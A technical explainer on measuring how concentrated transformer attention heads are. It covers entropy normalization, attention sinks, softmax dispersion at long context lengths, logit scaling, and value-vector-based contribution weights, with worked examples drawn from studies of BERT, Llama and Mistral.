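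The usual correction is to divide the entropy by ln n, which gives a score from 0 to 1. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) does this for image models, where every row covers the same number of patches. In a causal language model, row 10 covers 10 tokens and row 100 covers 100, so each row needs its own divisor. A head that attends evenly in every row of a 128-token text has a mean entropy of 3.88. Dividing this by ln 128 would give 0.80, wrongly suggesting that the head is somewhat selective. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) defines its score relative to the context visible to the head, so an even row scores 1 whatever its length.

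The corrected score reflects how selective a head is among the tokens available, whereas raw entropy reflects how many tokens it mixes together. The long-tailed row has a corrected score of 0.65. The even row scores 1.00 if its ten tokens are the whole text, which reverses the ranking by raw entropy. If the ten tokens belong to a text of 100 and the other 90 receive no attention, the even row scores 0.50 and the ranking again matches the one by raw entropy.

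Dividing entropy by ln n can also make a constant behavior look as if it changes. A head that always averages the latest eight tokens scores 0.43 at position 128 and 0.25 at position 4,096. Readers therefore need the raw entropy and the text length as well as the corrected score. Longer texts can also cause a head to spread its weights more widely, and the corrected score does not show how much of the spread comes from length.

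### Separating out the sinks

Suppose a head puts 0.7 of its weight on the first token and spreads the other 0.3 evenly over 99 tokens. Its entropy is 1.99, the same as if it spread all its weight evenly over about seven tokens. Leaving out the first token and rescaling the other weights to sum to one raises the entropy to 4.60, the maximum for 99 tokens, because the head is completely diffuse apart from this sink.

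In general, if the sink has weight a and the other weights have entropy H_rest after rescaling, the entropy of the whole row is

H = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a) + (1 − a) H_rest

The more attention the sink receives, the less the rest of the row affects the measurement. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) measured this effect in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, in *Contribution Weights*. The first token received 71% of the attention on average. Mean entropy was 1.21 with that token included and 2.61 without it. Attention spread evenly over about 3 tokens would have the first entropy, and attention spread evenly over about 14 would have the second.

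One remedy is to report a separate score for sinks. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the average weight that the first token receives from all query positions. This score misses sinks elsewhere in the text, but low entropy can't replace it. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) used each measure to select about 10% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Fewer than a fifth of the heads selected for low entropy were also selected for high first-token weight.

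### Negative weights

Entropy is undefined for negative weights, because a negative number has no real logarithm. This affects the Differential Transformer, which subtracts one attention map from another, and contribution weights, which measure the signed share of the output that each token supplies. Cunningham and Muça Cirone take the absolute value of each contribution weight and divide by the total before calculating entropy.

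Taking absolute values and dividing by their sum makes it possible to calculate entropy when some weights are negative, but it loses the signs. Weights of 1.5 and −0.5 become 0.75 and 0.25, with an entropy of 0.56 nats, the same as for weights of 1.5 and 0.5. Setting the negative weight to zero instead would leave only one token with any weight, and an entropy of 0. A paper that compares entropy across designs therefore has to state which transformation it used.

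Using their method, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that contributions in Llama 3.1 8B had a mean entropy of 1.79 with the first token and 2.27 without it, compared with 1.21 and 2.61 for attention weights. Contributions are thus more spread out than attention weights when the first token is included, but more concentrated when it is excluded.

### From rows to heads

A head has one row for every query, so a score for the head has to summarize many rows. Researchers usually average the entropies of the individual rows. The entropy of the average row is always equal to or higher than that average. In the earlier example of ten queries that each attend to a different key, every row has an entropy of 0, but the average row has an entropy of 2.30.

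Averaging the scores can still hide how much they vary. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) plots entropy query by query and distinguishes "rigid" heads, whose entropy stays fairly constant, from "dynamic" heads, whose entropy varies. Jaunet and colleagues plotted each head's 90% count, as a share of all the tokens, for about 1,500 image-question pairs. The share was always large for some heads and always small for others. For a third group, the distribution had two separate peaks, so the mean would describe a level of concentration that those heads seldom have. *DiffKV* (2024) reports similar variation in Llama 3 8B. The number of tokens needed to reach 95% of the weight differed between layers, between heads in the same layer and, for some heads, between requests.

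### BERT and RoBERTa

Early surveys of whole models found many examples of both patterns. Clark and colleagues calculated the mean entropy of each of BERT's 144 heads on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. They found diffuse heads in the lower layers and very broad attention in the last layer from the marker token that opens the input. BERT uses this token to judge whether two passages belong together. Its rows in the last layer had an average entropy of 3.89, the same as attention spread evenly over 49 tokens.

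At the other extreme, four heads on average put more than half their attention on the previous token, and five did so on the next token. Concentration on separator tokens was much more common. These tokens received more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10, although they typically made up only two of the 128 tokens.

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, sorted BERT's heads by the 90% count. They compared each head's median count over many texts with the text length, N.

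| Class | Median 90% count | With 512 tokens | Where most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | more than N/2 | more than 256 | first layer |
| II | more than N/8, up to N/2 | 65 to 256 | layers 3 to 5 |
| III | more than N/32, up to N/8 | 17 to 64 | last layers |
| IV | up to N/32 | up to 16 | layers 6 to 8 |

Even class IV, the most concentrated, is much broader than winner-take-all, since it includes heads that need 16 tokens to reach 90% of their weight. The classes also depend on text length. A head that needs eight tokens is in class IV for a 512-token text but in class III for a 128-token text.

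Class IV heads are most common in layers 6 to 8. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of the attention in these layers, among others, goes to separators. Many class IV heads are therefore probably concentrated on a sink. The 90% count does not show whether a head is concentrated on a sink or on an informative word.

Ramsauer and colleagues also trained a smaller BERT and followed its heads from the start. Many heads in the middle layers moved into class IV after 9,000 to 10,000 training steps, just as the model's error dropped sharply, and then hardly changed. The researchers asked whether this change was useful or an artefact that might even be harmful, which the timing alone does not show.

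*On the Distribution, Sparsity, and Inference-time Quantization of Attention Values in Transformers* (2021) counted the tokens needed to reach 50% of the attention weight in RoBERTa, a later model based on BERT. Most heads needed fewer than ten on average, which the paper describes as a strong focus. In the first layer, seven of the twelve heads needed more than ten. The number fell in deeper layers and rose again in the last two. But fewer than ten is a loose standard, since the even row in the example above needs only five.

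### Current language models

In measurements of more recent models, a few tokens also usually hold most of the weight. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) tested Llama 3 8B on 50 texts of 4,000 tokens, assembled from pieces of Wikipedia articles. A small number of tokens held 75% of the weight, especially in deeper layers. On 1,000-token texts, entropy was low in every layer and fell considerably after the first layer. These results cover only the last row of each text's attention matrix. They also include the first token, so sinks probably account for much of the concentration.

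Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, surveyed all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 2,048-token passages from four novels and counted sinks separately. The paper defined sinks broadly, as the start-of-text token, the first 64 positions, line breaks and any token that took more than 5% of a passage's total weight. Together, these tokens received 60% of the attention. The share was 84% in layer 2 but only 35 to 39% in layers 0 and 13.

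Oskin also recorded how often each head put at least 90% of its weight on sinks. The median head did so for only 3.8% of queries, and three quarters of the heads for at most 22.6%. So although sinks receive most of the weight on average, a typical head seldom puts nearly all of its weight on them.

The same survey classifies 1,005 of the 1,024 heads as "diffuse", meaning that no single kind of key holds a large enough share of the weight outside the sinks. Oskin sorted this weight by kinds such as the previous token, tokens 17 to 64 positions back, and distant content words. For the median head, the leading kind held 23%. Because the classification is based on kinds of key, it doesn't show whether a head concentrates on one token.

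So a head could put all its weight on one token in every row and still count as diffuse, if that token was the previous one in some rows and a distant word in others. Conversely, a head that always spread its weight evenly over the 48 tokens from 17 to 64 positions back would not count as diffuse, even though each of its rows would be diffuse.

Results from one model may not apply to another. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues looked for the 15% of heads with the highest average first-token weight in OLMo 2 7B Instruct, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the cutoff was only 0.077, so about 85% of the averages were below 0.08. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured a mean of 0.71 for Llama 3.1 8B. The two studies used different texts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

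The texts do have some effect on the cut-off and on where the qualifying heads are. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, the cut-off for the same OLMo model was 0.265. Qualifying heads were mostly in later layers on MMLU, but large shares were in early layers on PIQA.

Evidence on model size is mixed. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found similar distributions of most head scores in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, but a clear change at 14 billion. Further training to follow instructions changed the scores very little. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 models from 8 to 405 billion parameters on 170 prompts. Strong first-token sinks, defined using a cut-off of 0.8, were less common in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones.

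*Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) mapped the entropy of every head in two Qwen3 models of different sizes and found very similar patterns. Llama 3.2 1B had a different pattern. The Qwen3 models have the same number of layers and heads, and the paper concludes that entropy patterns are closely related to this configuration. But the Qwen3 models also come from the same developer, so similar training could explain the resemblance too.

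### Are heads usually winner-take-all?

In 2025, someone asked on an online forum whether the attention rows of large language models are typically close to one-hot, meaning one weight is near 1 and the rest are near 0. Someone replied from memory that they are not, because the largest weight is far below 90% for most heads.

Concentration matters to theorists, who often assume that attention rows are one-hot. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) studies idealized models in which each head attends only to the token with the highest logit. The assumption makes proofs easier, and the paper also defends it on the grounds that language models rely heavily on heads that focus on a few positions. But a head that gives comparable weights to a few positions is not one-hot.

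The forum reply gave a score and a cut-off. An answer based on measurement would also have to specify the model, the kind and length of text, which rows to count, what share of a head's rows must pass the cut-off, and whether to count attention sinks. Most of these choices can change the result.

Oskin's figures for Mistral-7B on novels agree with the reply, at least for sinks. The median head rarely gave 90% of its weight to all the sinks combined. The figures do not rule out rows in which a non-sink token reaches 90%.

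The average first-token weight of 0.71 in Llama 3.1 8B is much less informative. It could mean that every row has a first-token weight of 0.71 and none reaches 0.9, or that up to 79% of rows reach 0.9 and the rest put almost no weight on the first token. A histogram of the largest weight in each row, drawn once with sinks and once without, would show how many rows reach 0.9 for a given model and set of texts. In the largest Llama 3.1 models, where strong sinks are more common, the two histograms could well support opposite conclusions.

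## What theory says about when softmax spreads or selects

The share of rows that reach a weight of 0.9 also depends on the length of the text. Suppose that one token leads all the others by a logit gap g, and that the other n − 1 tokens have equal logits. Because only gaps matter, we can set the rivals' logits to 0 and the leader's to g. Softmax then gives the leader a weight of

w = e^g / (e^g + n − 1)

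The numerator stays the same as the text grows, but every extra token adds 1 to the denominator.

| Tokens in the row | Weight with a gap of 5 | Weight with a gap of 10 | Gap needed for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | over 0.99 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 0.60 | over 0.99 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.69 | 11.4 |

With a gap of 5 between the top logit and the others, the same head is winner-take-all over 10 tokens and diffuse over 10,000. The gap has to grow by about 2.3 (ln 10) for every tenfold increase in length to keep the top token's attention weight at 0.9.

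In a heatmap from a causal language model, later rows cover more tokens. If a head's highest score were always 5 above every other score, its strongest cells would be bright near the top of the grid and faint near the bottom. But even over 10,000 tokens, the highest-scoring token gets 148 times the weight of any other token, so the head would still look winner-take-all in a plot that rescales each row.

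### Why bounded logits lead to diffuse attention

In practice, competing tokens have unequal logits, but length has much the same effect. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the logits in a row of n tokens stay between fixed values m and M, however long the text, no weight can exceed e^(M−m)/n. This is because the largest possible numerator is e^M and the smallest possible denominator is n·e^m. As n grows, the bound falls to zero for every token, including the one with the highest logit.

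They then showed that a standard transformer has bounded logits. Its vocabulary is finite, so its input vectors come from a finite set. The small networks that process each position are continuous functions, which keep bounded inputs bounded. An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, which cannot be larger than the largest of them. So the vectors in every layer stay within limits that do not depend on text length, as do the logits, which are dot products of queries and keys. Therefore, in any softmax head that attends over the whole text, all the weights fall below any chosen threshold once the text is long enough.

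The theorem guarantees that a head becomes diffuse once the row is long enough, but for some heads that length may exceed any text the model is given. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread between the highest and lowest logits in Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In the 2B model, the spread averaged 5.69 across heads and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. With the average spread, no token in a 4,000-token row can receive more than about 7% of the weight. With a spread of 14.78, one token could still hold half the weight in a row of 2.6 million tokens.

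The effect appeared quickly in a much smaller model. The researchers trained a single head on sets of 5 to 16 items, each with a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten class labels. It had to name the class of the item with the highest priority. In the heatmaps, the head attended sharply to the correct item for sets of 16, then spread its weight as the sets doubled in size. Accuracy fell from 98.6% with 16 items to 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

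Length alone explains only part of this drop, because the top two priorities are also closer together in larger sets. When priorities are uniformly random, the average difference between the top two is 1/(n + 1). Sharpening the softmax after training, by an amount that depended on the row's entropy, raised accuracy at 1,024 items only to 57.7%. Always choosing the item with the highest logit would not solve the problem either, because that item is sometimes the wrong one.

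The theorem does not cover heads that attend only to a short window, or designs whose attention weights need not sum to one. Veličković and colleagues doubt that the Differential Transformer is an exception, because it subtracts one attention map from the other only after softmax, which may already have spread out both.

### Multiplying the logits by log n

If the gap has to grow with the logarithm of the length, an obvious remedy is to make it do so. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) proposes multiplying every logit by s ln n, where s is a number that the model learns. In the example with equal rivals, e^g becomes n^(sg), and the leader's weight is

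w = n^(sg) / (n^(sg) + n − 1)

The effect of this scaling depends on whether sg is above or below 1. If sg is 1.5, the leader's weight rises from 0.91 at 100 tokens to 0.99 at 10,000. If sg is 0.5, the weight falls from 0.09 to 0.01. If sg is exactly 1, the weight stays close to one half. The scaling therefore keeps attention on the leader as the number of tokens grows only if the leader's score advantage is already large enough.

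*Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses this boundary in a simplified attention layer. Every token vector has a similarity of 1 with itself and ρ with every other token, and the logits are these similarities multiplied by γ ln n. The critical value of γ is 1/(1 − ρ), or 2 if ρ is 0.5. If γ is below this value, each row of attention weights becomes almost even as the text grows, so every token receives nearly the same average. If γ is above it, each token attends only to itself.

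The concentrated regime in this model is no more useful than the diffuse one, because no information moves between positions. Its heatmap would show a bright main diagonal. Chen and colleagues found a more useful middle regime when they allowed each token to have a group of closer neighbours. For intermediate values of γ, nearly all the weight goes to that group. The group can still be large, because its size grows as a power of n, with an exponent that may be 1/2 or more. With 10,000 tokens, an exponent of 1/2 would give a group of about 100. If the group shared the weight evenly, each member would get about 1%, and the row would look diffuse on a heatmap even though it is selective under the theory.

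Unlike a trained language model, Chen and colleagues' model sets the query, key and value matrices to the identity, so a token always matches itself best. A trained head can instead attend most to the previous token, a verb or an attention sink. The basic model also makes all other tokens equally similar, although their later results allow a range of similarities.

### How fast should the logits grow?

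How fast the critical multiplier grows with n depends on the assumptions about the competing logits. Chen and colleagues show that if the logits are independent draws from a normal distribution, the multiplier grows only as √(ln n). The gaps among the top few logits then shrink in proportion to 1/√(ln n), so this growth is enough to offset the shrinkage. In the simplified layer, the gap between a token's similarity to itself and its similarity to the others stays at 1 − ρ regardless of text length, and the critical multiplier grows as ln n.

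In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead placed random keys on a sphere in d dimensions. As the text grows, more keys fall close to the query, so the head has to distinguish between keys at increasingly similar distances. For evenly distributed keys, the critical multiplier grows as n^(2/(d−1)). Even the largest weight approaches zero when the multiplier is well below this scale, while the nearest key gets nearly all the weight when it is well above. Around this scale, a few of the nearest keys keep substantial weights, whose sizes vary from one random text to another. In 64 dimensions the exponent is small, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens raises the critical multiplier by only 16%.

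*A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, by Hayase and Karakida (2026), explains why these answers differ. For each gap t, N(t) is the number of tokens, including the leader, whose logits are within t of the highest. The critical multiplier is the largest value of (ln N(t))/t over all gaps. In the example with a gap of 5, it is (ln n)/5, which is 0.92 for 100 tokens and 1.84 for 10,000. An ordinary softmax has a multiplier of 1, just above the first value and well below the second, which fits the leader's weights of 0.60 and 0.015.

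Hayase and Karakida then used the logits of two real models to estimate how this quantity grows as a power of ln n. The power was 1.7 to 2.3 for Qwen-7B-Chat, on texts longer than those it was trained on, and 0.5 to 0.7 for a GPT model with 124 million parameters. Qwen's perplexity was lowest with powers of 2 to 2.5, although its built-in rule uses 1. When the GPT model could learn a separate multiplier for each position, the learned values grew with a power of about 0.4. The exact powers are less certain than the finding that Qwen's is above 1 and the GPT model's is below 1, because the fits use only four or six lengths per model and ln n changes little over such ranges.

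Scaling can still help a trained model considerably. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 345-million-parameter model on texts of 8,192 tokens. When they extended the text eightfold, mean attention entropy rose from 4.44 to 7.07, equivalent to going from about 85 equally weighted tokens to about 1,180. The rise of 2.63 exceeds ln 8 (2.08), so the heads spread their weight over a larger share of the text as well as more tokens.

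Hu and colleagues then multiplied the queries by a factor that grew slowly with the logarithm of the position, reaching about 1.2 at the longest of these lengths. This halved the rise in entropy. Accuracy at finding a single fact hidden in the text rose from 1% to 100% without retraining. On a harder task that required following a chain of variables, accuracy rose from 0% to only 21%, compared with 54% at the training length.

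### How heads learn to select

The theories so far take the logits as given. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies how heads learn logits that favor one token. In its single-location model, each text contains a few tokens made of random noise, and one of them, at a hidden position, also carries a signal. The task is to output that token. The signal is a mixture of a few fixed directions, and the mixture changes from text to text. Each head learns one vector, and a token's logit is its dot product with that vector. The model averages its heads' outputs with equal weight.

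When a signal has one constant part and one part whose sign flips at random, all the heads first align with the constant part, because it helps on every text. In this unspecialized phase the heads stay nearly identical, until small differences from random initialization grow and separate them. Some heads then match the positive version of the flipping part and others the negative. In simulations with 10,000-dimensional tokens, the unspecialized phase began at a training time of about 1, measured as steps multiplied by the learning rate, and specialization began at about 10. When the signal varies along more directions, the heads learn them in stages, starting with the one that varies most.

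Specialization creates a problem for softmax. A head that matches the positive version of the signal has no match when the signal is negative, but its weights must still sum to one, so they fall on noise tokens. The equal average then includes that noise. Sagitova and colleagues compared softmax with two alternatives.

Softmax-1 adds one to the denominator:

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [1 + exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ)]

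With softmax-1, a head can bring its total attention weight close to zero by making all its logits strongly negative. With four tokens at −5, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.25, while softmax-1 gives them a total of 0.026. On a heatmap, the softmax-1 row is faint because the head is nearly off, not because it is averaging the text. Length also weakens this effect, since 10,000 tokens at −5 would receive a total of 0.985. The paper's version replaces the fixed offset with one learned for each head, and also learns an overall scale. Whether softmax-1 removes attention sinks in language models is a separate empirical question.

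Bayes-softmax uses a single denominator for all the heads, so a head with strong matches reduces the weight of heads with weak ones. Its name comes from the Bayes-optimal estimator, the one with the lowest possible average error. When the signal can take only a limited number of forms, Bayes-softmax can achieve that error with one head for each form.

Sagitova and colleagues proved that if the signal can point in opposite directions, the error of ordinary softmax stays above a fixed minimum however strong the signal is. The error of softmax-1 can approach zero as the signal gets stronger. But when part of the signal is constant, as in the two-part example, every head can match it to some extent, and softmax and softmax-1 perform similarly. In a test with images of handwritten digits as signals, softmax-1 and Bayes-softmax both had lower errors than softmax. The softmax heads learned blends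 of several digits, while the Bayes-softmax heads learned distinct digits.

The advantage of abstaining depends heavily on the set-up. The model has one layer, a query that doesn't depend on the text, and no learned value or output matrix that could filter out noise. Each text has around five or ten tokens, and exactly one matters. Language models have many layers, and several tokens often contain useful information. Sagitova and colleagues note that redundant heads do almost no harm in another simplified task. Staged specialization appears in both tasks, so it is the safer result to generalize to larger models.

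### Comparing heatmaps of different lengths

The first formula in this section also works in reverse. A weight of w in a row of n tokens corresponds to a gap of

g = ln[w(n − 1) / (1 − w)]

over equal rivals. A weight of 0.60 over 100 tokens and a weight of 0.13 over 1,000 both correspond to a gap of about 5. If a paper printed the first for a new design and the second for an old one, the new design would look much sharper, although text length could explain the whole difference.

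Logit scale can make heatmaps misleading in the same way. Doubling every logit in the 1,000-token row raises the top token's weight from 0.13 to 0.96 without changing the order of the tokens. A design that produces larger queries or keys can therefore have sharper heatmaps even if its heads are no better at distinguishing relevant tokens from irrelevant ones.

Stable sharpness also doesn't guarantee that a head selects the right text. Hu and colleagues compared two designs, Native Sparse Attention and HiLS, that let each query attend to a fixed number of text blocks. When the text grew from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens, entropy changed little in both, by 0.31 and 0.20 on average. On the task with a single hidden fact, some part of HiLS ranked a block containing the fact first in 97% of cases at 8,192 tokens and 98% at 65,536. For Native Sparse Attention, the figure fell from 29% to 10%.

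## Why a large attention weight can contribute little

A token can receive most of a head's attention weight and still contribute little to the head's output if its value vector is small. Attention heatmaps don't show value vectors.

### Weight times size

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, introduced norm-based analysis, which takes the size of the value vectors into account. They wrote a head's output at position i as

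yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the vector of token j as it enters the layer, and f(xⱼ) is its value vector after multiplication by the head's part of the layer's output matrix. Each term has size wᵢⱼ‖f(xⱼ)‖, where the double bars denote length. An attention heatmap plots only wᵢⱼ, which would be a fair guide to size if all the value vectors in a head were about equally long.

Value vectors within a BERT head differ in length. On 992 Wikipedia passages, the standard deviation of the lengths within a head was on average 22% of the mean, and in one head of the second layer the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The separator tokens, which receive much of BERT's attention, supplied little of the output. The weight on a separator and the length of its value vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so large weights tended to go with short vectors. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and periods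 and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

Clark and colleagues had guessed that heads attend to separators as a "no-op", an operation that does nothing, and the short value vectors support that guess. The no-op is much like the null pattern that Vig saw in GPT-2.

BERT also reduces the contribution of common words, which attention weights barely reflect. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent and found that rarer words tended to have longer value vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75. The correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06. In a German-to-English translation model, they extracted more accurate word alignments from the lengths of the weighted value vectors than from the weights alone. Earlier attempts to extract word alignments from attention may therefore have been disappointing partly because they ignored the value vectors.

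### Adding direction

Length alone misses cancellation. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can add up to almost nothing. To account for this, Cunningham and Muça Cirone calculate each contribution weight from the part of the weighted value vector that lies along the direction of the output:

cᵢⱼ = ⟨oᵢ, wᵢⱼṽⱼ⟩ / ‖oᵢ‖²

Here oᵢ is the output at position i, ṽⱼ is the value vector after the output matrix is applied (the same as f(xⱼ) above), and the angle brackets stand for the dot product. The weighted value vectors add up to oᵢ, so their dot products with oᵢ add up to ⟨oᵢ, oᵢ⟩ = ‖oᵢ‖². The contributions in a row therefore sum to one, as attention weights do, but some can be negative.

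A dot product is the product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Substituting this into the definition splits a contribution into three factors:

cᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ × (‖ṽⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, ṽⱼ)

These are the attention weight, the relative length of the value vector and its alignment with the output.

Suppose a sink has weight 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.05, and a content token has weight 0.2 and a value vector of length 1. The weighted vectors have lengths 0.04 and 0.2. If they point the same way, the output has length 0.24 and the sink supplies 0.04/0.24, or 17%, of it. If they point in opposite directions, the output has length 0.16, so the sink supplies −25% of it and the content token 125%. The table adds two cases in between.

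| Cosine between the two value vectors | Length of output | Sink's contribution | Content token's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same direction) | 0.24 | 17% | 83% |
| 0 (perpendicular) | 0.204 | 4% | 96% |
| −0.2 | 0.196 | 0% | 100% |
| −1 (opposite) | 0.16 | −25% | 125% |

All four cases look the same on an attention heatmap, with a strong cell for the sink and a faint one for the content token.

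A token with a contribution of zero can still affect the output. With a cosine of −0.2, the sink's vector is perpendicular to the output, so its contribution is zero, but removing it would turn the output by about 12 degrees. The percentages can be extreme when two vectors almost cancel. If the content token's value vector had a length of 0.25 and pointed directly away from the sink's, the sink would contribute −400% of a tiny output and the content token 500%.

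To compare heads, Cunningham and Muça Cirone use a version of the measure that divides by the output of the whole layer, so a head that adds almost nothing gets small contributions. By this measure, the first token in Llama 3.1 8B supplies 14% of the output although it receives 71% of the attention. The exact figure is uncertain because the paper reports identical numbers for the 3B and 8B models, which suggests a copying error. In the 1B model, the first token receives 63% of the attention and supplies 24% of the output.

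The same paper shows attention and contribution heatmaps together, on different colour scales. The attention scale runs from 0 to 1, and the contribution scale from −0.01 to 0.15. The fading of the first column is real, since the narrower scale would make a positive contribution look stronger. But a contribution of −0.25 looks the same as one of −0.01, so the heatmaps don't show how strongly a sink opposes the output.

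Attention weights are a much better guide to the contributions of later tokens than to that of the first token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the weight alone explained 45% of the variance in the contributions of later tokens, and the weight multiplied by the cosine explained 83%. For the first token, the weight explained only 8%, while relative length multiplied by the cosine explained 73%. A bright cell in a later column of a heatmap is therefore moderate evidence that the token contributes, while a bright first column is almost no evidence that the first token does.

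### Removing tokens to compare the measures

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested whether contribution weights identify the tokens a model relies on. They ranked the tokens in each head by four measures:

- the attention weight
- the attention weight multiplied by the length of the value vector
- that product divided by the length of the layer's output
- the absolute value of the contribution weight

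They averaged each score over all the later positions that could attend to the token. They then set the value vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, layer by layer, and measured the change in perplexity. If the ranking is good, zeroing the top tokens should raise perplexity much more than zeroing the bottom ones, which should have little effect.

The models were Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, and the texts came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Raw attention weights were the least faithful measure and contribution weights the most faithful. Including the length of the value vectors helped, dividing by the length of the output made little difference, and including direction improved faithfulness the most. On question-answering and language tasks, Llama 3.1 8B also kept its accuracy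 at higher removal rates when removal was based on contribution weights.

Raw weights do poorly partly because the test favours measures that include the value vector. Setting a value vector to zero removes exactly wᵢⱼṽⱼ from the output. The finding that direction helps more than length is more informative, because both come from the value vector.

The main test also excluded sinks from removal, because removing them does disproportionate damage even though they carry no meaning. The researchers identified sinks as tokens with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the start-of-text token. In an appendix test that allowed sinks to be removed, the models collapsed immediately when the tokens with the highest attention weights were removed, but degraded more gradually when those with the highest contribution weights were removed.

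Cunningham and Muça Cirone read the collapse as a failure of attention weights, which rank meaningless tokens first. But the test counts a measure as better if removing its top tokens does more damage, so the same result would favour attention weights. Qwen3-8B has several sinks, and most of the measures rated some of them as unimportant, so the model also got worse early when the researchers removed tokens from the bottom of the rankings. Contribution weights are therefore the better guide to which tokens supply content, but they can underrate tokens that the model needs for another reason.

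### Are sinks idle?

Researchers disagree about the reason. Some regard a sink as a place for a head to put attention weight it doesn't need elsewhere. Oskin, for example, describes the sink's value as innocuous and argues that without a sink, a head with nothing useful to add would inject noise.

The main evidence for this view is that sinks have short value vectors. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) found that in five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, the sink's value vector was typically 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as an ordinary one in the same head. *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over many steps and have no causal mask. The sinks in these models move between steps, but in one of the models, LLaDA, their value vectors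 had a mean length of 2.36, compared with 7.60 for other tokens.

Sinks can also have short keys, as *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports for the first token. The logits are still high because the key lies at a small angle to the queries. Su and colleagues say it is still unclear how training shortens the value vectors.

A head in the first layer of Gemma 7B shows how attending to a token with a short value vector could be useful. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* describes the head as attending sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start-of-text token. In the example text, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start-of-text token has the shortest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere.

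A token with a short value vector can still contribute the largest single term in the sum. A sink with a weight of 0.7 and a value vector of length 0.15 contributes a term of length 0.105. If 100 other tokens share the remaining weight equally and have value vectors of length 1, each contributes a term of length 0.003, although together they may add more than the sink. Mudarisov and colleagues recorded whether the largest term at each position came from the sink, the current token or any other token. The sink was the most common source in about a fifth of the heads in Llama-2-7B and three fifths of those in Llama 3.2 1B.

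The size of a head's output is therefore a better test of whether the head is idle than how much it attends to a sink. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared 12 scores by switching off the heads each score selected and testing the models on MMLU questions. The average length of a head's output vector, relative to the other heads in its layer, ranked first in 8 of 14 models and in the top three in 13. On average, they could switch off more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. A score based on first-token attention would have missed more than 7% of the inactive heads.

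#### The case for suppression

Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks actively suppress information. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's value vector had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 with the value vectors of later tokens, which had a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with one another. When a head gives small weights to many tokens, the component their value vectors share adds up to an unwanted drift. A sink whose value vector points the other way subtracts some of that drift.

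This predicts that a head's output can be smallest when the sink takes most of the weight but not all of it. If the sink has weight a and value vector s, and the rest of the row has a weighted average value of r, the squared length of the output is

‖o‖² = a²‖s‖² + 2a(1 − a)⟨s, r⟩ + (1 − a)²‖r‖²

Suppose ordinary value vectors have length 1 and pairwise cosines of 0.2, while the sink's value vector s has length 0.2 and a cosine of −0.2 with each of them. If a head spreads the rest of its weight over many tokens, the weighted average r of their value vectors has ‖r‖² of about 0.2, and ⟨s, r⟩ is −0.04. The head's output has length 0.20 when the sink takes all the weight, but only 0.14 when it takes 75%, so the output is smallest at a sink weight below 1. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found the predicted dip in measured outputs.

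Mudarisov and colleagues found the same opposition in all five of their models, with typical cosines of −0.1 to −0.2. They interpret the sink as a learned subtraction rather than a pure no-op. Their measurements show that the vectors point in somewhat opposite directions, but not that the model depends on the subtraction.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested that dependence by gradually shrinking the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B. Perplexity rose steadily on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens. This is evidence against the idea that the vector does nothing, but the test does not isolate the effect of the subtraction. The first token can attend only to itself, so shrinking its value vector also changes its own representation in later layers, including the keys that attract attention to it. The edit also applied to every head in those layers, and some heads may use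 the first token to pass on something else.

#### Sinks with different jobs

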